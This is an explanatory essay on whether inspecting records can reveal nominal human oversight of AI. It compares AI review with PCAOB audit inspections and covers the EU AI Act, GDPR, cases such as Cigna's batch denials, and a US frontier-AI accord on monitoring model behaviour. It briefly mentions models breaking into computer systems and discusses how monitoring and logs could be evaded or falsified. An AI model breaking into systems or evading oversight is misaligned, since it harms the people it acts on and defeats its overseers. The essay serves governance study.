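# Can inspecting documents show whether human oversight of AI is real?

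## Nominal oversight and the comparison with financial audits

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and intervenes when something goes wrong. Laws and company policies increasingly call for it. A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, usually shows compliance by keeping records of who reviewed what and when. An outside body checking compliance will mostly read those records. This kind of check, called a documentation inspection, works only if careful reviewers leave different records from careless ones.

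In an invented example, a city housing office uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant or refuse applications for rent support, and no recommendation should take effect until a caseworker approves it. One caseworker approves 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. An inspector finds a complete record of every approval, with the application, the recommendation, the caseworker's name, the time and a reason chosen from a menu. Yet the caseworker may have read every application and found the system right each time, or may have read none of them.

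### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is real when a person has the time, information, skill and authority to catch errors and change the outcome, and uses them. It is nominal when a person is assigned and recorded as the reviewer but does not examine the work closely enough to catch or stop errors. The difference is partly one of degree, since a caseworker may read the first fifty applications of the morning properly and skim the rest.

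Researchers on AI oversight have arrived at similar conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the job into monitoring and intervention. To monitor, overseers need the right information and must notice signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and a practicable step to take. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions: the overseer can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions, and has intentions that fit the role. An overseer who will not make the effort fails the last condition even if they meet the other three. A deployer can show an inspector a job description as evidence of authority and a certificate as evidence of training, but there is no comparable document for attention or effort.

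Other writers call nominal oversight "ceremonial" review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently. Nominal oversight is slightly broader because it also includes reviewers who have that capacity but don't use it.

It takes three forms, which are not equally easy to see from a file.

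In an absent review, nobody looked at the case. The caseworker may have run a script that approved everything, or a colleague may have filled in the forms at the end of the month. Any sign-off (a dated mark by which a named person states that they did or reviewed a piece of work) is then false, and an inspector has some chance of finding a fact that contradicts it, such as the reviewer being on leave that day.

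In a late review, someone checked the decisions, perhaps carefully, but only after the refusal letters had gone out, when it was too late to stop any errors the reviewer found. The sign-off date makes this clear unless it was backdated, meaning recorded as earlier than it really was.

In an inattentive review, the right person reviews the work on time but doesn't really examine it. This is the hardest form to detect, because every entry in the record can be true. A very high approval rate is the obvious clue, but a weak one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its programming tool approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, and took this as a hint that manual review can become habitual. But Anthropic acknowledged that most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and it was making the case for replacing manual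 approval as the default. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a reviewer who approves nearly everything unchanged may be overseeing a good model or merely approving as a formality. A high rate of corrections doesn't settle the matter either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends reading such rates together with individual cases.

A real dispute closely resembles the housing office case. Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used an algorithm to compare the procedure in each claim with a list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patient files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied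 more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

In ProPublica's account, the review was somewhere between absent and inattentive, because a doctor clicked before the denial went out but never looked at the patient's records. The patient whose case opened the story had received a letter with a medical director's signature, but such a letter doesn't show how quickly doctors reviewed cases. The reporters learned this from former employees and internal records, including a spreadsheet that counted each doctor's cases.

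The courts have not yet decided whether the signatures counted as genuine review. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a lawsuit against Cigna go ahead. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At that stage a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible. By August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, witnesses were still giving depositions, and the trial was set for November 2027. Few inspectors will ever have that much evidence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running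 AI systems, supports the judge's reading on conceptual grounds. It argues that having to approve every decision does not make someone an overseer if they do it without genuine judgment.

### How auditors supervise an audit

Accountants faced this problem long before AI. A public company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm audits them by testing the figures and publishing an opinion on whether they are sound. The firm's staff, many of them junior, do most of the testing. For example, they might match each invoice in a sample of sales to proof that the goods left the warehouse.

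An engagement partner is responsible for an audit and for supervising the people who carry it out. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules and inspects the auditors of public companies. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the partner and any senior staff who help must review whether the team did and documented the work, whether each test met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusions. They should supervise more closely where the risk of error is higher, and take into account each team member's skill. The partner can delegate some of the reviewing but remains responsible for it, and must personally read enough of the file to judge the most important decisions and the evidence behind the opinion.

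In an engagement quality review, a second reviewer from outside the audit team then evaluates the team's significant judgments. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires someone competent to lead the audit, and normally bars anyone who led either of the two previous audits. This reviewer talks to the team and reads documents, and may approve the report only if unaware of any significant deficiency, such as insufficient evidence. The firm can't let its client use the report without that approval.

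Auditors record all of this in workpapers, the documents in an audit file that show what the team tested, what it found, and who did and reviewed the work. The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work from the file and tell who did it, who reviewed it and when. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor who samples invoices can note that the sample began at invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it, so that someone else could pull the same invoices. Supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report.

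The PCAOB recognised early that initials alone prove little. Its *Auditing Standard No. 3* called for proper workpapers behind every initialled step in an audit program, the list of planned steps that staff tick off as they go. The present documentation standard, AS 1215, requires enough detail for an outsider to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the tests, but the same passage requires only a name and a date for the supervisor's review. For the quality reviewer, AS 1220 also requires a record of which documents the reviewer read. An inspector may therefore be able to retrace a junior's work invoice by invoice, but find only a sign-off much like the caseworker's for the partner's review of it.

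### Why the comparison is useful

In both financial audits and AI oversight, an outsider who wasn't present must judge from a file whether a person really oversaw work that another person or an AI did.

| | Financial audit | AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Audit staff | AI system |
| Oversees it | Engagement partner | Human reviewer |
| Checks again | Engagement quality reviewer | In some organisations, a senior colleague or compliance officer |
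| Leaves as evidence | Workpapers and sign-offs | Approval records and system logs |
| Inspects from outside | PCAOB inspector | Regulator or outside auditor |

Writers on AI governance more often compare the auditor of an AI company to the auditor of a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) develops this comparison at length. It treats system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, as the counterpart of financial statements, and it credits financial auditing with showing that independent professionals can review highly sensitive information. It also warns that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and may miss systemic problems. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites Michael Power, who criticized financial auditing in 1997 as a "ritual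 of verification".

Evidence from audits is more valuable because there is little direct evidence on AI oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work in the field is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Audit regulators, by contrast, have spent two decades reading the files of working professionals.

Checks on AI oversight are also likely to rely on documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes governance audits, which cover human oversight and escalation, as the cheapest layer of auditing. These audits rely mainly on interviews, document review and walkthroughs of procedures, and they can fail to reflect what the technology does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that audits under ISO/IEC 42001,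 an international standard under which organisations can certify their management of AI, check that management processes exist but not whether the staff involved understand the system.

### Where the comparison is weak

The plainest difference is scale. An audit takes weeks or months, and a partner leads only a few a year. The invented caseworker, at 400 approvals a day, produces about 100,000 in a working year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each output as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that decays into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. For systems made up of several interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all. No inspector can read 100,000 approvals, but they contain patterns, such as how long a typical approval took, that a partner's single sign-off does not.

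Audit inspectors also have detailed standards to check a file against, but few comparable standards exist for AI so far. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to be able to understand a high-risk system's capabilities and limitations, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the Act poorly specifies how much they must understand. Inspectors will struggle to call a review inadequate if they can't say what an adequate one consists of.

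Automatic logging could make inattentive review easier to spot in AI oversight than in a financial audit. Auditors write their own workpapers, whereas software can record when a reviewer opened a case and what appeared on the screen without relying on the reviewer's account. The AI Act already requires some archiving of system logs, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes. The deployer usually controls these logs, however, so they are not fully independent evidence.

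Errors also come to light differently. When audited accounts turn out to be wrong, the company may have to publish a correction, called a restatement, and researchers can count restatements. A wrongly refused applicant may give up. In an internal document described by ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its system.

On balance, it would be more informative to find that audit inspectors miss nominal oversight than that they detect it. If inspectors with detailed standards and relatively few files still miss it, an inspector of AI oversight who works from sign-offs alone should not expect to do better. Success in audits would be weaker evidence about AI oversight, because it might depend on those advantages.

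### What the audit evidence has to answer

Missing oversight should be easy for inspectors to notice, such as when a partner's sign-off is blank or nobody senior examined a difficult estimate.

Inspecting documents may not reveal faked oversight. People who backdate a sign-off or invent a workpaper do it to satisfy inspectors, so inspectors could be good at finding gaps and still accept a complete but false file.

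Inspections can also be tested by whether the audits they fault are more likely than others to end in a restatement of the accounts. If they are not, inspectors might be judging the paperwork rather than the audit, although restatements are an imperfect count of bad audits. This test matters for inattentive review because every entry in the file can be true even when the reviewer paid little attention. An inspector's verdict on the quality of the review then needs some check from outside the file, and later errors in the accounts are one of the few available.

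## What the rules require of human oversight of AI, and how it becomes nominal

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must appoint those people. These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a school place or public assistance. The invented housing office would probably have the deployer's duties, since its system affects who gets rent support.

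The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems, such as the housing office's, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that have their own EU safety rules.

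### What the AI Act requires, and what a file can prove

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system could cause harm, follow its performance after sale and monitor it in use. An inspector can check whether the system can keep a log by reading documents, or by running it and seeing whether a log appears. The article is less clear about what the log must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. The housing office's log could comply with Article 12 and record every recommendation the system made, but nothing about what the caseworker did next.

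Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a plain log may not show whether anyone could have intervened. Janssen treats a legal finding as a yes-or-no question about particular events, which a record can answer only if some procedure, applied to the record alone, would always give the right answer. Whether a human could have intervened depends on whether someone had authority at the moment of decision and enough time to use it. A plain log shows only that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. The entries could be identical whether a supervisor stood ready or nobody was on duty, so no procedure could tell the two cases apart from the log alone.

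Janssen proposes also recording the legal category of each event and the relation on which the finding depends, here the reviewer's authority and the time available. These additions make an answer possible, but it could still be false, because someone can omit or falsify entries. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases from increasingly detailed records, but has not reported results. Even the most detailed record could show only that the caseworker had 72 seconds and the power to refuse, not how they used them.

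Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

A technical file can prove part of this. Screenshots show whether there is a button for rejecting a recommendation, and the manual shows what the provider told deployers about errors. Whether people can oversee the system effectively depends on how they behave when they use it, and the provider can find that out only by having overseers use the system and observing what they catch. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, design documents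 contain only a prediction that oversight will work.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A file can easily show two names, but it is much harder to show that the second person checked the match independently and did not just agree with the first.

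The duty that matters most to the housing office is in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Documents can prove the appointment and the training. Authority is harder to prove, because a job description may allow caseworkers to overrule the system while their manager marks down those who do. The best evidence of authority is a case in which a caseworker overruled the system, the decision stood, and the caseworker was not punished. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. A deployer's records could still show that such a person was properly appointed. Article 26 also sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle and no minimum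 time for each.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An inspector can verify this from the logs, but six months is short compared with the seven years for which the PCAOB requires auditors to keep their workpapers. An inspector who visited the housing office in December might find no logs from before June, even though the office had broken no rule. If so, an applicant who was refused in March and whose appeal had only just reached a tribunal would have no log to use as evidence.

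The logs' value as evidence also depends on who could have changed them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade audit evidence from 0 to 3 by the most powerful party that could not have altered it undetected. Logs that an AI provider controls get a 1, because the AI agent cannot tamper with them but the provider can. Logs get a 2 only if an outside witness holds enough information to expose later changes.

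*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes digitally signing records of the work that AI agents do on software, which helps guard against tampering. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, a company that sells software tools, yet they acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a record is complete or its claims true. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the list of human reviewers optional. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

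Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's technical requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone systems do this themselves by examining their own quality management and technical documentation. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. Systems embedded in regulated products follow the assessment procedure for the product. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade auditors' independence from 0 to 3 and give self-review a 0.

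Documents can prove that an assessment took place, but neither kind of assessment can establish that oversight is real, because both happen before the system goes on sale. The assessor checks the provider's work under provisions such as Articles 12 and 14. The assessment doesn't cover the deployer's duty to appoint overseers under Article 26. If the provider's tests don't satisfy a notified body, it can test the software directly, but it cannot test the caseworkers who will oversee the system, because the deployer has not yet appointed them.

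The 2026 amendments also left the application dates slightly mismatched. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems but does not mention Section 5, which contains Article 43. Article 43 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first requirements that providers must assess take effect.

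### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

An older European rule already applies to the housing office. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to escape it by placing an employee at the end of the process.

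European data protection authorities anticipated nominal oversight in guidelines they adopted in final form in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The authorities also tell organisations to record how far a person is involved and at what stage.

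This test is close to the definition of real oversight, and documents can prove only part of it. An organisation can document that a reviewer had authority and that the relevant data were on the screen, but those records don't show whether the reviewer considered the data. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a similar law, warns in its guidance on AI that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A regulator taking this approach does not have to prove that a caseworker was inattentive, because the housing office has to show that the caseworker paid attention, which it could hardly do with a list of sign-offs.

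Courts have begun to apply the European test. Drivers sued the ride-hailing company Uber after it deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud, and their lawsuit brought the company's human review to light. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 it did not persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that their part was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier step. It held that a German credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Having a loan officer at the bank does not necessarily change that. An inspector who checks only the final sign-off may therefore miss the actual decision, because the score may have determined the outcome before anyone at the bank saw the file.

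### The American accord and its auditors

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It applies to frontier models, the most capable ones, and mainly addresses dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, such as breaking into computer systems. It has little to do with caseworkers, but outsiders will face the same problem of judging whether a company's own people are really watching the models.

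*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should monitor their models with internal controls during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

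The accord calls for external auditors to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Proof that the controls exist would not be enough. A company with a detailed procedure for investigating alarms could still fail if its staff closed every alarm unread. But the clause does not specify what evidence the auditors must see or what standard they should apply. Setting off a false alarm and timing the response might count as an assessment, but so might reading the procedure and a sample of closed tickets.

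According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the White House announced in early December that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

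The announcement also describes the auditors' job differently from the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If auditors take that literally and help monitor the models, they will become part of the system of controls they are meant to assess under the accord.

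A signed contract will prove that a company met the December deadline. If a company misses a deadline, there may be no formal consequence. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism when the accord was signed.

The companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this arrangement 2 out of 3 for independence. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but the PCAOB inspects those auditors' work, and the accord creates no equivalent inspection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both articles are by people who sell such assessments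 and could profit from stricter rules, but the worry about undercutting is reasonable because a client who only needs a report has little reason to pay for a more thorough one.

### How oversight becomes nominal

Oversight can become nominal without anyone intending it, often because there is more to review. Kainan and Hershman cite an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. Unless reviewing gets faster or the company assigns more people to it, growth like that leaves less time to review each change.

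AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, put the same pressure on individual users. An agent that asks permission before each risky step may ask dozens of times in an afternoon. In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for its programming agent, Claude Code, at 93%. It later gave a figure of 97%, which means users refused about one request in 33. The rise does not prove that users became less careful, because the agent may have improved or begun asking about safer things.

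Some users stop approving individual steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, a user with few recorded approvals may be overseeing the agent better than one with hundreds. These figures are public only because Anthropic measured its own product and chose to publish the results.

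Time pressure can be built into the software. Cigna's doctors reached 1.2 seconds a claim because the system let them deny claims in batches instead of one at a time. A former company doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to deny fifty. No doctor could have used that process carefully at the same pace.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine even when they have the power to correct it. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a system that scored unemployed people and sorted them into three groups, which determined the kind of help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the override rate, the share of outputs that human reviewers change or reject, was 0.58%. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, brought the scheme to public attention after obtaining documents through freedom of information requests.

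A rate that low could mean that the system was nearly always right. Researchers who studied the scheme gave other reasons, including that clerks lacked time to think about the result, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. The fear of supervisors matters as much as the belief in computers, because clerks can blame the system if they accept a bad score but not if they change a good one. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because its rules belonged in a statute, and the government later abolished it. An override rate alone can't distinguish deference from justified agreement. Experimenters can separate the two by showing reviewers advice that the experimenters know is wrong.

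Finally, a reviewer may have authority on paper that managers take away in practice. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth's algorithm predicted how long an older patient would need in a rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. Employees could depart from the prediction, but according to internal documents and former staff, managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of it, later tightened to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the tool to proceed.

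An inspector who read only patients' files at naviHealth could have found a qualified person's name in each and no sign of the target. The inspector might have found the problem quickly by asking how managers measured their staff. Deployers can also design the form to discourage disagreement. In 2024, the campaign group Privacy International obtained UK Home Office documents describing an immigration tool that prompted officials for a written explanation if they rejected its recommendation, but not if they accepted it.

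The first public evidence in these cases came from insiders, litigants, campaigners and one developer, not from inspectors reading review records. This is only weak evidence against inspection, because few authorities had begun to inspect AI oversight, and corrections that inspectors secure privately are seldom reported.

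## How audit inspections work and what deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB publishes a report on each of its inspections. The law that created the board, reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires it to test firms' supervisory procedures as well as review selected audits. The most quoted figure from these reports is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. Such a deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued its audit report.

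### One inspection, step by step

The 2025 inspection of BDO USA, one of the six largest US audit firms, is typical. The PCAOB inspects BDO every year because it regularly audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects other firms at least once every three years. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and read parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

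Inspectors first choose which audits to review, and the firm has no say. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) covers 29 audits, mostly of 2024 accounts. Inspectors chose 22 for their risk and six at random. A "target team", which concentrates each year on a few current risks, inspected the remaining one. In 2025 those risks included audit work that firms send to offshore service centres.

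An audit may count as risky because of the company's industry, size or large operations in emerging markets, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* also lists the audit firm, the partner and their inspection history as risk factors. Inspectors also choose some audits at random, which makes it harder for a firm to guess which files they will open.

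The inspectors then tell the firm which audits they have chosen and typically spend about a week on each. A firm that found out much earlier could tidy its files, as KPMG did using leaked inspection lists.

A week is too short to retrace an audit that took months, so inspectors read only parts of the file. They tend to choose areas that are complex, have a high risk of serious error, or have often been audited badly before. At BDO they looked at revenue in 21 of the 29 audits and at inventory in only six. For each area, they read the workpapers and interview members of the audit team.

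According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors who suspect a deficiency discuss it with the firm and may read further documents. If they still believe there is a problem, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in its report. The firm also sees a draft of the report, and the published version usually includes the firm's response.

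Part I of the report is public. Part I.A describes the audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the companies. Part I.B lists other breaches of the PCAOB's rules, and Part I.C covers the firm's independence from its clients. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning how it manages, trains and monitors its auditors. By law, Part II stays secret if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. A firm-wide weakness in supervision would belong in Part II, so the public might never learn of it.

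Ten of BDO's 29 audits appeared in Part I.A. One client, a health care company, planned to sell some of its business units and recorded an expected loss larger than the book value of certain units. BDO's auditors did not notice that this broke accounting rules, and the company restated its accounts after the inspection. In another audit, BDO used a client's payroll data to test revenue without checking that the data were accurate. In a third, there was substantial doubt that the client could stay in business. BDO accepted that management's plans had removed the doubt, but its only evaluation of management's forecast was to learn how the company had prepared it.

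These findings resemble inattentive review, since the auditors had the document but did too little with it. Part I.B contains a more blatant example. In two of the 22 audits that inspectors checked for this, BDO's published audit report described procedures that the firm had not performed. This may have been careless drafting. It did not count towards BDO's deficiency rate, which includes only Part I.A findings.

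A finding in any part of the report is not a ruling that the firm broke the law. Inspectors can refer a serious case to other authorities or to the PCAOB's enforcement division, which investigates separately.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors read a file as the experienced outsider described in AS 1215, the documentation standard. This is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. A file can pass even if it is too technical for a lay reader, but it fails if an experienced auditor would have to rely on the audit team's memory to understand what the team did and concluded.

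Suppose a partner spends an afternoon challenging a junior's valuation of a factory and is eventually satisfied, but nobody writes down the discussion. The partner can tell an inspector about it, but under AS 1215 an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that someone did the work, though it can help clarify written evidence. The firm could therefore receive a deficiency even though the partner did review the valuation.

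An inspector can also pass a review that never happened. If the partner signed the valuation without reading it and the junior happened to do it well, the workpaper would satisfy the inspector. An interview might reveal that the partner hadn't read the valuation, but only if the inspector asked about it.

The PCAOB says its inspections are also limited because inspectors see only what the auditor kept on file and what the audited company has published. They have no direct access to the company's management or books. In the payroll case, inspectors could tell that BDO had not tested the data, but they could not check the payroll to see whether the data were wrong.

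For this reason, the PCAOB warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts contain a serious error, and that a report should not be read as assurance that the rest of a firm's work is sound. Inspectors can also miss a false workpaper. If an auditor claims to have matched an invoice to a delivery note, for example, inspectors cannot ask the client's warehouse whether the goods left.

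An inspector with only the housing office's records would face the same limit. The inspector could see that a caseworker had approved a refusal without checking a payslip, but could not tell what the applicant really earned.

### Deficiency rates since 2020

The PCAOB reports deficiency rates for all inspected firms and separately for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025) gives the figures through 2024, and Jha gives those for 2025.

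| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (later 38%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The 39% rate for 2024 was an estimate the PCAOB published before it had finished all that year's reports. Inspections lag behind the accounts by about a year, so the 2024 rate mostly describes audits of 2023 accounts.

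The Big Four's deficiency rates fell gradually during the 2010s, according to *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, from the trade blog Going Concern. Deficiency rates rose steeply after 2020, and the PCAOB described a decline in audit quality coming out of the pandemic.

The average deficiency rate for all firms combines groups with very different rates. In 2025 the rate was 18% at US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year and that belong to no global network, down from 52%. It was 32% at smaller US firms outside the networks, down from 53%, and 58% at foreign firms outside them, down from 76%. In Jha's account, the rate rose only at the global networks' foreign member firms, from 24% to 26%. The PCAOB inspects most small firms only every three years, so each year's average also covers a different set of them.

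Results from other countries did not show the same improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), to which the PCAOB belongs, surveys its members about their inspections of firms in the six largest networks. In the latest survey, of 52 jurisdictions, 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since, reaching 34% in 2024. IFIAR called this "a troubling trend" and asked the networks to find out why.

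The IFIAR and PCAOB figures are not directly comparable, because national regulators choose audits and define findings differently. Still, both sets of results suggest that whatever happened at the largest US firms did not extend throughout their networks.

### The dispute over the 2025 results

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest audit firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the counts used to calculate the deficiency rates.

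| Firm | Deficient audits in 2024 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

EY's rate had been 37% in 2023, so it fell to 5% in two inspection cycles.

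George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, doubts that the firms improved this much. Kramer gave the reasons in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026).

Kramer first rules out luck, putting the odds that random variation explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. Anthropic's AI model Claude did the calculations, and Kramer checked them. Strictly, these odds are how often an improvement this large would occur if nothing had changed. They don't show whether audits got better, the audits selected were easier, or inspectors became more lenient. Kramer concludes from them only that something specific must have changed.

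Kramer also argues that the fall was too fast. If the Big Four's deficiency rate had followed its trend since 2022, it would have been 17% in 2025, or 14% if the trend starts in 2023, rather than 8%. But 2022 and 2023 were bad years. The four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020. Deloitte's was 4% that year, as Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and PwC's was 9% in 2022. If the firms were recovering from a slump, 8% is still low but less surprising than Kramer's trend lines suggest.

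Kramer's other evidence concerns the regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members under the second Trump administration. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In July 2026 a large law firm advised that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

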